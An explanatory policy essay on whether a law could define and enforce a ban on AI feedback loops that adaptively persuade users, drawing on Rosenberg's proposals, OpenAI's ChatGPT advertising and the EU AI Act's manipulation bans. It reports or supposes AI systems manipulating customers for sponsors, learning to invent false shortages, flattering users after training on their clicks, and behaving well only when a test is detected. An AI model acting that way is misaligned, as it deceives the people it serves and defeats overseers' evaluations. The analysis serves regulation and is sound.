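# Could a legal ban on AI feedback loops around users be defined and enforced?

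## What a feedback loop around a user is

A feedback loop around a user is a cycle in which a system acts on a person, measures how the person reacts, and changes its next action to get closer to a goal. Many digital products already contain one. A video feed logs which clips a viewer finishes and uses that to pick the next clip, and a sales chatbot can switch arguments when the customer hesitates. Engineers call this a control loop and use it to keep rooms, machines and vehicles near a chosen state.

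Some writers want the law to ban AI systems from running such loops on people to persuade them. Others would ban harmful manipulation by any means, or specific design features such as endless scrolling, or particular techniques and sensors. Some see no need for a new ban. The AI researcher François Chollet raised the worry about such loops before today's chatbots existed, in his essay *What Worries Me About AI* (28 March 2018). In a one-line summary, he urges developers to give users AI as a tool for gaining more control over their own circumstances, rather than use it to manipulate them.

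### From the thermostat to the customer

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal by means of feedback. Its stock example is the household thermostat, which has four parts. The house is the *system* being controlled. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The temperature the owner wants is the *reference*, and the thermostat itself is the *controller*, which turns the heating up or down. If the owner sets 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, the controller works on the difference:

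error = reference − measurement = 20 − 18 = 2

The heating runs until the error is close to zero. The controller works without information about why the house is cold, so it responds in the same way to an open window and a frosty night, which produce the same error.

In *The Manipulation Problem*, the virtual-reality researcher Louis Rosenberg (2023) replaces the house with a person. The user is the system being controlled. The sensor registers the user's reactions, which can include typed or spoken replies, tone of voice and, through a webcam, facial expressions, eye movements and pupil size. The controller is an AI agent, which varies its persuasive tactics as a thermostat varies the heat. The reference is the aim of a third party, such as a company that wants a sale or a state that wants people to believe something. Rosenberg's later paper, *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector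 for Human Manipulation* (2026), keeps this diagram and adds sensors that smart glasses could carry, including location trackers, eye trackers and heart-rate monitors.

Once the parts are in place, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It directs some influence at an individual user.
2. It detects the user's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats these steps to get as near to the objective as it can.

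Rosenberg concedes that the everyday word for this sequence is "conversation". A good salesperson also listens for resistance and changes the pitch. He replies that AI systems will be more perceptive than any salesperson, hold far more data about the customer and get better at handling each customer over time. The diagram does not prove these predictions. Testing whether adapting to reactions makes AI more persuasive requires experiments.

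A chatbot also differs from a thermostat in a way that matters for drafting a law. A thermostat has a separate thermometer and a dial for setting the temperature. In a text chatbot, a single language model both interprets the user's last message and writes the next reply, and the reference may be only a sentence in the model's instructions. The system doesn't have to calculate an error. A developer could add a running estimate of how likely the customer is to buy, but the loop works without one, so an inspector who examined the system's components might not find one that corresponds to the loop.

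Nor does the diagram require a manipulator. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, also treat the AI as the controller and the user as the thing regulated, but they describe the two as collaborating towards an objective, and the objective they propose is to keep harm to the user as low as possible. Between the AI and the user they place the interface, which does two jobs: it presents the output and it collects the response. They write the cycle as

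O(t+1) = f(O(t), α · I(t))

Here O(t) is what the system shows at time t, I(t) is the input that the interface picks up from the user, and α sets how much that input affects the next output. If α is zero, the user's reactions change nothing and the influence is *open-loop*, like a billboard. If α is above zero, the influence is *closed-loop*. The interface can also distort I(t) before it reaches the AI. On TikTok, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, viewers have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the screen to find the "not interested" button. This discourages them from signalling dislike, so the loop runs on data that underreports it.

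In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) contrasted fixed and adaptive influence using speed humps and Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new route from the car's position and live traffic. Neither forces the driver to do anything. The navigation system is a closed loop with a sensor, a controller and a person whose behaviour it steers, just like Rosenberg's sales agent. The two differ in whose goal serves as the reference. Few people would want to outlaw the navigation system, because the driver chose the destination.

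Control theory also distinguishes negative from positive feedback, and the difference matters for a ban. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which shrinks the gap between the measurement and the goal, and so does the persuasive agent in Rosenberg's diagram. Positive feedback amplifies whatever is already happening, as when someone lingers over a few gloomy videos, the feed offers more of them, and the person watches more. The feed's operator may have set a target for viewing time but none for gloom. A rule aimed at systems that push people towards a chosen belief or purchase therefore fits the persuasive agent well but the feed poorly.

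### Three speeds

A loop can close within one conversation (fast), across many sessions with the same person (medium), or across all users (slow). These loops need different data, and different people often run them.

The *fast loop* needs only the current conversation, meaning the messages so far and any voice or video the product takes in. The model adapts its next reply to the user's last message, without any change to its internal parameters. Whoever deploys the assistant and writes its instructions operates this loop. Because the data comes from the conversation itself, a law against storing personal data would leave the fast loop largely intact.

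The *medium loop* needs a record that outlasts the conversation, such as a memory file, a profile or a purchase history, and an account or device to link it to. The platform that holds the record runs the loop. Rosenberg expects platforms to log whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on each person. He adds in his 2026 paper that the person doesn't gain similar knowledge of the platform, because one platform can use many different voices and faces.

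Advertising in ChatGPT is an existing, more modest example. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company chooses advertisements partly by the topic of the current chat. Topic matching alone is not a loop, because it ignores how the user reacted to earlier advertisements. If ad personalisation is switched on, however, OpenAI can also use past chats, memory, and which advertisements the user hid or engaged with. Using those reactions creates a loop across sessions. The loop changes which advertisements the user sees, and OpenAI states that ads run on separate systems and do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

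The *slow loop* uses ratings, clicks, sales or A/B test results from many people at once. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups two versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. The developer or platform then changes the product for everybody, including people who supplied none of the data. OpenAI's advertising business has a commercial form of this loop. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* page for advertisers, which is separate from the one for users, offers campaigns that optimise towards "conversions", or actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. When OpenAI began testing ads, it also committed in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* to using early ad performance and feedback to improve relevance.

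The slow loop can also change how the chatbot talks. In the best-documented case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring those responses with several reward signals, and making responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days after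 the rollout finished.

OpenAI unintentionally trained its model to flatter users. People tend to reward agreement, and the training used their clicks as a target. The company then released the model to everyone. It also found that the memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, so loops that run at different speeds can affect each other. Almost a decade earlier, Yeung had sketched a similar division between feedback from the individual's own behaviour, feedback to the designer for storage and reuse, and feedback from trends across the population. She sorts loops by where the data come from and where they go, but sorting them by speed makes it easier to see which records would be evidence of which loop.

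### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

Suppose a company runs a shopping assistant that works by text chat, with no camera or microphone. A manufacturer of household goods pays for it, and the assistant's instructions are to sell that manufacturer's products where possible.

A customer asks for a vacuum cleaner at around $200. The assistant recommends the sponsor's model at $280 and praises its suction. She answers that it looks nice but is more than she had in mind. In the fast loop, the model classes her answer as hesitation over price, stops mentioning suction, and says that the vacuum costs $28 a year over its ten-year guarantee. She buys it. In the medium loop, the platform stores a note that this customer is persuaded by guarantees but not by technical performance, so when she comes back in the spring for a coffee machine, the first reply opens with the guarantee. In the slow loop,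 the company retrains the model every few weeks on its conversation logs and counts each completed sale as a success. Replies like those that preceded sales then become more common for all customers, including new ones.

As many as three businesses may share the work, with the sponsor supplying the objective, the platform holding the memories and a model developer doing the training. We can't tell from the story whether the customer was harmed. She may have paid $80 for nothing, or she may own a better vacuum cleaner than the one she would have picked alone. If the instructions were to find her the most durable machine for under $200, the same sensing and memory would serve her interests.

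Existing products are already close to this example. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, in which 61.2% chose a sponsored book when a chatbot was instructed to promote such books, compared with 22.4% with an ordinary search page. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (16 September 2026), the company is testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an advertisement in ChatGPT chat with an agent sponsored by a business. A trade report from before the launch, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type*, described agents that follow the advertiser's instructions, so in control terms the sponsor sets the reference.

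The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reported that OpenAI's test involves some US advertisers, that a clear label marks the conversation as advertising, and that OpenAI keeps that conversation separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. The imaginary assistant lacks these separations. It also learns more, since it keeps a record of winning arguments and trains on sales.

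### Legal terms

A *per se ban* forbids a listed practice without proof of harm in the particular case. A driver who exceeds a speed limit, for example, commits an offence even on an empty road. Under a per se ban on persuasive loops, the shopping assistant would be unlawful as soon as it adapted its pitch to the customer's hesitation in order to make the sponsor's sale, even if she was happy with her vacuum cleaner. Rosenberg (2026), in a short essay on human resilience, proposes a rule of roughly this kind, with opt-in exceptions. The authority would still have to prove that the loop existed and what it was for.

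An *effects test* makes a practice unlawful only if it causes, or is likely to cause, a stated effect such as significant harm. Applying the test requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the practice. That is close to guesswork for one customer and one vacuum cleaner, but ordinary statistics are enough when there are a hundred thousand customers and half of them used a version without the adaptive pitch. The company, however, is the party that can run that comparison.

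*Intent* is what a person or company meant to bring about. It differs from a system's *objective*, which is the goal the system is built, trained or instructed to pursue. Suppose that retraining on completed sales teaches the assistant to invent shortages, because customers who think stock is low buy faster. The company deliberately pursued the objective of sales, but the lies could arise without any employee intending them. A law can require intent, require only knowledge or carelessness, or disregard the company's state of mind. For slow loops, this choice may decide most cases.

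The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Normally it rests on the regulator or customer who brings the complaint. Here the company holds the instructions, stored notes and training records, so a legislature might shift the burden to the company. For instance, it could presume that an adaptive sales agent is unlawful unless the company shows otherwise.

Finally, a law can require *checks before release*, as with new medicines, or rely on *checks after release*, as regulators mostly do with misleading advertisements. A check before release covers the product as it is that day. By June, the shopping assistant that passed in March has a different model, and a memory of each customer that did not exist at the time of the check.

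## The case for banning the loop itself

A structural ban would make persuasive feedback loops illegal per se, whatever the system said. Supporters think a pitch that adapts to the user differs in kind from an advertisement, so laws written for advertisements won't cover it.

### Why an adaptive pitch might need its own rule

Rosenberg, who filed a US patent application for "Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising" in 2005, compares social media campaigns to buckshot fired at broad groups and writes that conversational agents could work more like heat-seeking missiles. An advertiser on social media can choose who sees a message, but the message stays the same when a reader objects. A chatbot can respond to each objection as it comes up. A banner praising the vacuum cleaner's suction would have failed with a customer who cared about price, but the shopping assistant lost little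 by opening with suction because it could try again.

As evidence that AI does this better than people, Rosenberg cites a 2024 Swiss experiment in which participants debated either GPT-4 or another human. Those who faced GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. The result supports his claim that AI can out-argue people, but it doesn't show that the loop is responsible, because the human opponents could adapt too.

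In his January 2026 essay, Rosenberg also argues that someone wearing an AI assistant in a pair of glasses or an earbud can't tell whether control lies with the wearer, the agent, the company that deployed it, or some blend of them. A bicycle amplifies the rider's effort but leaves the steering to the rider. The assistant takes input from its wearer and gives back advice that changes what the wearer does next, so the two behave as a single system. The same problem can arise without a wearable device. When the shopping assistant tells the customer that the vacuum works out at $28 a year, she can't tell whose interests it serves, because the sentence is true and the assistant could say the same thing if it were working for her.

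Others share this worry about hidden goals. The position paper *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) warns that users may become unable to tell commercial content from objective information. Senator Markey's office made a similar point in a letter about chatbot advertising, saying that ads inside an active, personal conversation, unlike ads seen in passive browsing, could look like any other reply. Labelling ads helps only partly because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, users can't see how a model was trained and so can't check whether a company has also tuned the unlabelled answers to favour a product.

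Supporters of a ban argue that evidence of harm will come too late for regulators who wait for it, and they point to social media. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, recalls that around 2017, when he co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, platforms began to let outside researchers see internal data. US law did not require this access, so the companies could end it at any time. An effects test may therefore leave the companies under suspicion in control of the evidence needed to prove harm.

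In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) adds that some effects may never count as harm. If a chatbot persuades someone to switch brands, that person has not suffered "significant harm", the threshold in the EU's AI Act. But millions of such switches would give a great deal of power to whoever steers the chatbot.

The history of social media supports early action more clearly than it supports this particular ban. Goutbeek lists infinite scroll among the features that probably made social media more addictive. But infinite scroll works without measuring users' reactions, so a ban on feedback loops would not have covered it.

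### Rosenberg's wordings

Rosenberg has worded the proposed ban in several ways. In the 2023 paper, he asks regulators to consider barring platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. He suggests, for example, barring them from tracking emotional reactions in real time through the voice, the face or other biometrics. In an undated article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he proposes banning AI systems from using "real-time human feedback for persuasive purposes", and he names verbal as well as emotional reactions.

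Rosenberg presents a further version of this proposal in *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, which is in the library of the XR Guild, a group concerned with virtual and augmented reality. He proposes restricting or banning real-time loops that maximise an agent's influence. He also suggests banning the storage of data about how individual users respond to different persuasive tactics.

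The January 2026 essay proposes the most elaborate rule. It would bar conversational agents from forming closed loops around people to talk them into any action, belief, decision or perspective they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people had asked for help, Rosenberg would allow closed-loop influence only in medicine, health and education, case by case, and only for those who opt in.

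The wordings give different results for the shopping assistant's three loops.

| Wording | Switching from suction to price (fast loop) | Using the note about guarantees (medium loop) | Retraining on sales (slow loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg 2023, general rule | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rosenberg 2023, emotion-tracking example | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| CEPA article | Forbids | Probably permits | Probably permits |
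| Rosenberg, XR Guild text, if enacted as a full ban | Forbids | Forbids storing the note | Probably permits |
| Rosenberg January 2026 | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear |

A ban on emotion tracking would be the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a product analyses webcam or microphone data. But it would miss the shopping assistant, which analyses neither.

Adding verbal reactions, as the CEPA article does, brings text chat within the rule. Read literally, the wording would also forbid the assistant to answer her objection to the price by bringing up the guarantee, though it could keep praising the suction. It is unclear whether the assistant could mention the guarantee if she asked about it. The term "real-time" also leaves a gap, because a note from the autumn that shapes a pitch in the spring is hardly real-time feedback.

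The XR Guild text closes most of that gap. Inspectors could look for the forbidden records, which is easier than judging a conversation. But the platform could delete the note, keep the full transcript of the vacuum sale and let the model reread it before the next sale. The model could infer from the transcript what the note had stated, and a court would have to decide whether the transcript counts as data about her responsiveness.

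Under the 2026 wording, it wouldn't matter whether she had asked to be persuaded, because shopping is outside the three permitted fields. The company might argue that she requested help buying a vacuum cleaner, and she could answer that she asked for one at around $200 and never asked to be persuaded to spend $280. The rule would also apply to an assistant that worked for the customer, if it tried to argue her out of buying a flimsy machine. A budgeting coach could not push a client even at the client's request, although a language tutor could push a pupil who had opted in.

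The 2023 and CEPA wordings restrict welcome persuasion even more, because they contain no exceptions. Taken literally, they would stop a chatbot from adapting its encouragement to a smoker who had asked for help quitting. The 2026 rule also covers only conversational agents, whereas the 2023 rule covers "platforms" and could apply to a video feed.

All the wordings have trouble covering the slow loop. The company could turn off live adaptation and give every customer the script that had sold best in a thousand A/B tests. That script would reflect earlier customers' reactions but would not respond to the current reader's. The wordings also require a persuasive purpose, so they would probably all have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not intend to persuade anyone of anything. Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, would instead ban training data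 that teaches models about human weaknesses.

Rosenberg's 2026 essay also proposes requiring AI agents to tell users whenever they speak on behalf of a third party. It would be "even better", he writes, to prohibit conversational advertising entirely. Under the disclosure rule, the shopping assistant would have to say that a manufacturer pays for it, but the loop could continue. A ban on conversational advertising would end the arrangement whether or not the assistant adapted its pitch. To prove a breach, a regulator would need the sponsorship contract and the assistant's instructions, but would not have to show that a loop existed. That makes the ban simpler to enforce than one on the loop itself, but it covers only paid persuasion. If "advertising" means speaking for a third party, a manufacturer could still run the same adaptive assistant on its own website.

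### Goutbeek's argument from incentives

Goutbeek targets the business model that gives companies a reason to build persuasive loops. With a subscription, the provider pays for the computing power each prompt uses, so the ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. Advertising income instead grows with how much time people spend, how intimate their disclosures are and how easily they can be influenced.

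Social media is again the precedent. Platforms first served users well at a loss, then began to favour advertisers once users could not leave without losing touch with their friends. Chatbot users can leave without losing touch with friends, but Goutbeek expects emotional attachment to keep them from leaving. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the model protested, and the company restored it within days.

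Harmful loops can arise without advertising, though advertising may strengthen the incentive to build them. Subscription companies also have a reason to build them, because a subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o almost nine months before it announced any advertising.

Goutbeek makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), an EU consumer-law regulation. The European Commission proposed the DFA on 11 November 2026, some months after the paper appeared, and legislators have not yet adopted it.

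The first would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A provider could carry advertisements only if it showed that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. For a general chatbot this comes close to a full advertising ban, because people in distress write to it whatever its maker intended. Goutbeek answers the objection that advertising pays for free access by arguing that AI therapy that works should go through medical approval and reach patients through health services, and that nobody is wronged by losing free therapy that doesn't work. This doesn't address the loss to a student who uses the same free chatbot for homework.

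If a broad restriction proves politically impossible, Goutbeek would settle for a ban on paid influence inside AI-generated responses.

The second proposal is a duty of care wherever people use a system in emotionally sensitive ways, regardless of how the company markets it. Providers would have to involve clinicians in design, monitor outcomes and refer users to professional care when appropriate. The law would forbid certain practices, such as a companion making users feel guilty for ending a conversation or presenting itself as in love with them. Users could also take their data to a competitor, which would make it easier to leave a companion they are attached to.

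The third is an independent testing programme modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Chatbot testers would look for problems such as guilt-inducing farewells and safety responses that weaken over a long conversation. The DFA would bar providers from obstructing the tests and require them to show consumers the results.

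The advertising restriction and the duty of care probably wouldn't apply to the shopping assistant, since few people would confide in it. The fallback would apply, because a sponsor's instructions shape the assistant's recommendations. That is paid influence inside a response, even if the assistant never adapts to anyone.

### Advertising in ChatGPT since the paper

Goutbeek wanted legislators to act before advertising revenue became part of what AI companies are worth, but that commercial interest now exists. When the paper appeared on 17 April 2026, OpenAI had been testing ads for about two months, beginning with adults on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. By late August the pilot was expanding in 31 European markets, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Advertising Pilot In 31 European Markets* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)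 announced that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

The way advertisers pay has moved in the direction Goutbeek feared. They first paid for each thousand views, but OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* introduced the option to pay per click, which ties spending more closely to what people do after seeing an ad. By October, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported, advertisers could more easily send sales data from their own systems back to ChatGPT Ads. The feedback loop can now measure purchases as well as what happens in the chat. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model helps select ads by interpreting the user's intent over several turns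 of a conversation.

OpenAI says this machinery selects advertisements and does not change ChatGPT's answers. If so, the practice that Goutbeek's fallback would ban has not begun there. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. These voluntary safeguards meet part of Goutbeek's first proposal, but they apply to each conversation separately. They don't remove the incentive, because a user who grows attached to ChatGPT during an ad-free conversation about grief may see ads when they return the next day to plan a holiday.

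Sponsored Agents come closer to the conduct Rosenberg wants to ban. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that users can explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions. *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a newsletter item from before the launch, reported that advertisers could also give the agent product listings and forms for collecting customers' details.

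Such an agent has everything it needs for a fast feedback loop. If it changes its argument to make a sale when a user hesitates, both the CEPA wording and the January 2026 wording forbid it. The emotion-tracking example permits this if the agent works by text.

Goutbeek's fallback is harder to apply to Sponsored Agents. A sponsor pays for the agent's replies and an AI writes them, which fits the words "paid influence" in "AI-generated responses". Yet the user has clicked on an advertisement and entered a separate, labeled conversation. Sponsored Agents comply if the fallback is meant to keep hidden sponsors out of answers, but not if it is meant to stop advertisers from using the persuasive power of conversation. The drafters would have to say which they meant.

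## The case for banning harmful manipulation by any means: the EU AI Act

A law can also ban harmful manipulation regardless of the technique used. Under such a rule, an AI system is unlawful if it impairs people's ability to choose and harm follows, whether it works through a feedback loop, a fixed script or an image flashed on a screen. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already contains a rule of this kind.

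The main attraction of a rule against harmful manipulation is that it allows harmless influence without needing an exception. Rosenberg's loop bans need one to let a chatbot help a willing smoker quit. The rule also covers conduct that a loop ban misses. A sales script that a company has refined in a thousand A/B tests and then uses unchanged can still deceive customers, and a feed can leave a viewer in despair even if nobody made that its goal.

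Such a rule should also remain useful as technology changes, because a regulator could apply a test of impaired choice to devices that don't exist yet. Terms like "conversational agent" and "real-time" fit only the products of a few years. The drawback is that someone has to prove how the system affected a person's decision and what harm resulted.

### The text in force

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

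1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

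A plausible causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission explains that it also omits the phrase about informed decisions because such vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make them.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but points (a) and (b) kept their wording, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

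The amendment added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2026. Neither requires proof of significant harm. A provider breaks them by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. EU legislators are evidently willing to drop the harm test when an inspector can recognise the forbidden output by looking at it. A manipulative sales conversation is harder to recognise, because one assistant may give good advice in the same words that another uses to serve a sponsor.

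The Commission's guidelines give the fullest account of the manipulation bans, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines.

### Technique

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The Commission treats a technique as subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects on them. Its examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. They also include misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another, although this stretches the ordinary meaning of "subliminal" a good deal.

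The Commission interprets purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, steer behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. For example, a system might play background audio that makes users anxious, or tailor highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Tailoring messages this way could easily involve a feedback loop. The Commission says AI's adaptability can make manipulation more effective, but it does not treat adapting as an offence in itself.

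The ban also covers manipulation that nobody intended. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It may also learn them because they win approval from the people whose ratings steer its training, which is roughly how GPT-4o learned to flatter. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

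Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people or has that effect. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam, and a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. A chatbot that makes up facts by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health and elections. Telling users they are talking to a machine lowers the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that some people may still be misled.

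### Impaired decisions

A system can meet the third condition through its objective or its effect. The Commission illustrates the effect with a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and leads them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the provider has broken the law even though it meant well. The provider could have avoided breaking the law by taking suitable precautions.

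The Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret "materially distorting" behaviour. Under that law, an authority must show that a practice was likely to change the decision of an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. It does not have to prove that anybody's decision actually changed. Even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the choice.

The average consumer is of little use as a benchmark when every customer hears a different pitch, so the Commission allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals where manipulation is very personalised. This concession is important for feedback loops because a system might select an argument about guarantees that works on one customer but would not persuade most shoppers.

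The Commission also sets a demanding standard for an informed decision. People should understand their options, the risks, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Hardly anyone who uses a video feed could meet that standard. If a court applied it literally, much ordinary personalisation would count as impairing decisions, and it would stay lawful almost entirely because the ban also requires harm.

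### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe, lasting and widespread it is, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Encouraging someone to self-harm meets the threshold, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not, at least for healthy adults.

Harm that builds up slowly can also count. The Commission writes that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. Even short-lived and reversible effects may become significant if they happen often enough. A regulator could therefore rely on months of conversations that each did little harm, provided it could show their combined effect.

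Adding up small harms across many people is harder. The Commission lists the number of people affected as a relevant factor, but it says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. Goutbeek's example of chatbots persuading millions of people to switch brands would probably fail that test because no single customer loses much.

The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable. A provider can point to its testing, safeguards and compliance with other laws, and it is not responsible for harm from causes outside its control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life unknown to the provider.

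### Exploited vulnerability

The clearest feedback loop in this part of the Commission's guidelines is an example under Article 5(1)(b) of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses the results to create personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The game acts, measures and adjusts, much like Rosenberg's sales agent. It falls under the ban because it exploits children's limited self-control and is likely to harm them seriously. A learning app that measured children just as closely to teach them fractions would still be lawful.

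Other examples include scams aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and advertisements for predatory loans aimed at poor postcodes. The social or economic situation can be temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt. But the Commission excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, and it also excludes targeting by broad clues such as someone's phone model. A companion chatbot that exploits lonely adults could therefore be banned only under Article 5(1)(a), which requires proof of a forbidden technique.

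### Lawful persuasion

Recital 29, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act, protects two kinds of practice. Medical treatment may use manipulative techniques if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, do not count as harmful manipulation "in themselves", so an advertisement can still break the rule through what it does.

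The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by how open the system is. A persuasive system gives people accurate information, explains what it is trying to do and leaves them able to judge, whereas manipulation is usually covert and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense. So a language-learning system may use subliminal techniques on students who know about them and have freely agreed.

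One pair of examples comes close to the dispute over feedback loops. A company that openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support is persuading. A company that secretly infers their emotions, and offers more expensive products at the moment they are most likely to buy, is manipulating. The sensors may be identical. (Article 5 bans emotion recognition outright only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.)

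But the Commission says that even manipulative systems fall outside the ban if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, such as a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A music service may infer listeners' moods and choose songs to match, as long as it doesn't play too many depressing ones. A companion app may simulate emotion to keep users engaged if it does not foster unhealthy dependence. Most of these products could run feedback loops that Rosenberg's broader wordings would forbid.

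### The shopping assistant under Article 5

Suppose the company behind the shopping assistant operates in the EU. It uses an AI system there, so the first condition holds.

Whether the technique is manipulative is arguable. The assistant's claim that the vacuum cleaner costs $28 a year is true, and the customer can read it. Salespeople divided prices by the length of a guarantee long before chatbots existed. But she does not know that a manufacturer pays for the recommendation, and the Commission expects lawful persuasion to be open about its aims. A regulator could argue that hiding the sponsor while adapting the pitch to her hesitation is manipulative. If the company clearly disclosed the sponsorship, that argument would be much weaker and the case would probably fail at this point.

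With the sponsor hidden, the case reaches the third condition. The customer had around $200 in mind and spent $280, so she may well have made a different decision because of the pitch. It is less clear that the pitch appreciably impaired her ability to decide. She knew the price and the length of the guarantee, and nothing stopped her from looking elsewhere. The one relevant fact she lacked was who was paying for the advice.

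Significant harm is the first element of the ban that the sale clearly doesn't meet. She paid $80 more than she had planned, but she owns a working vacuum cleaner. The ban therefore doesn't cover this single sale, whether the pitch came from live adaptation, a stored note or retraining on other people's purchases.

The problem remains even if retraining teaches the assistant to invent shortages. The technique would then be plainly deceptive, and the false claim could well distort her decision, but her loss would still be around $80. If 100,000 customers each lost that amount, they would lose $8 million together, but on the Commission's reading each of them would still need to suffer a significant effect for the ban to apply. Ordinary EU consumer law has no such threshold, so it is better suited to dealing with invented shortages.

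The medium loop is the most likely to cause enough harm, because it can return to the same person. Suppose the platform learns that she buys whatever comes with a guarantee, and uses this for three years to sell her things she can't afford. If she is also deeply in debt and the system exploits that, Article 5(1)(b) might apply. The regulator would still have to show how much of her spending the assistant caused.

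### Objections to the wording

Legislators have already addressed part of the best-known criticism. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, examined the Commission's 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable through age or disability. She argues that influence becomes manipulative when its intent is hidden, even if its content is visible. For example, a tobacco company might pay influencers to include cigarettes in posts seen by teenagers, who notice the cigarettes but don't realize they are part of a campaign. A ban on subliminal content would not cover this, or AI's growing ability to find the weak points in one person's decisions.

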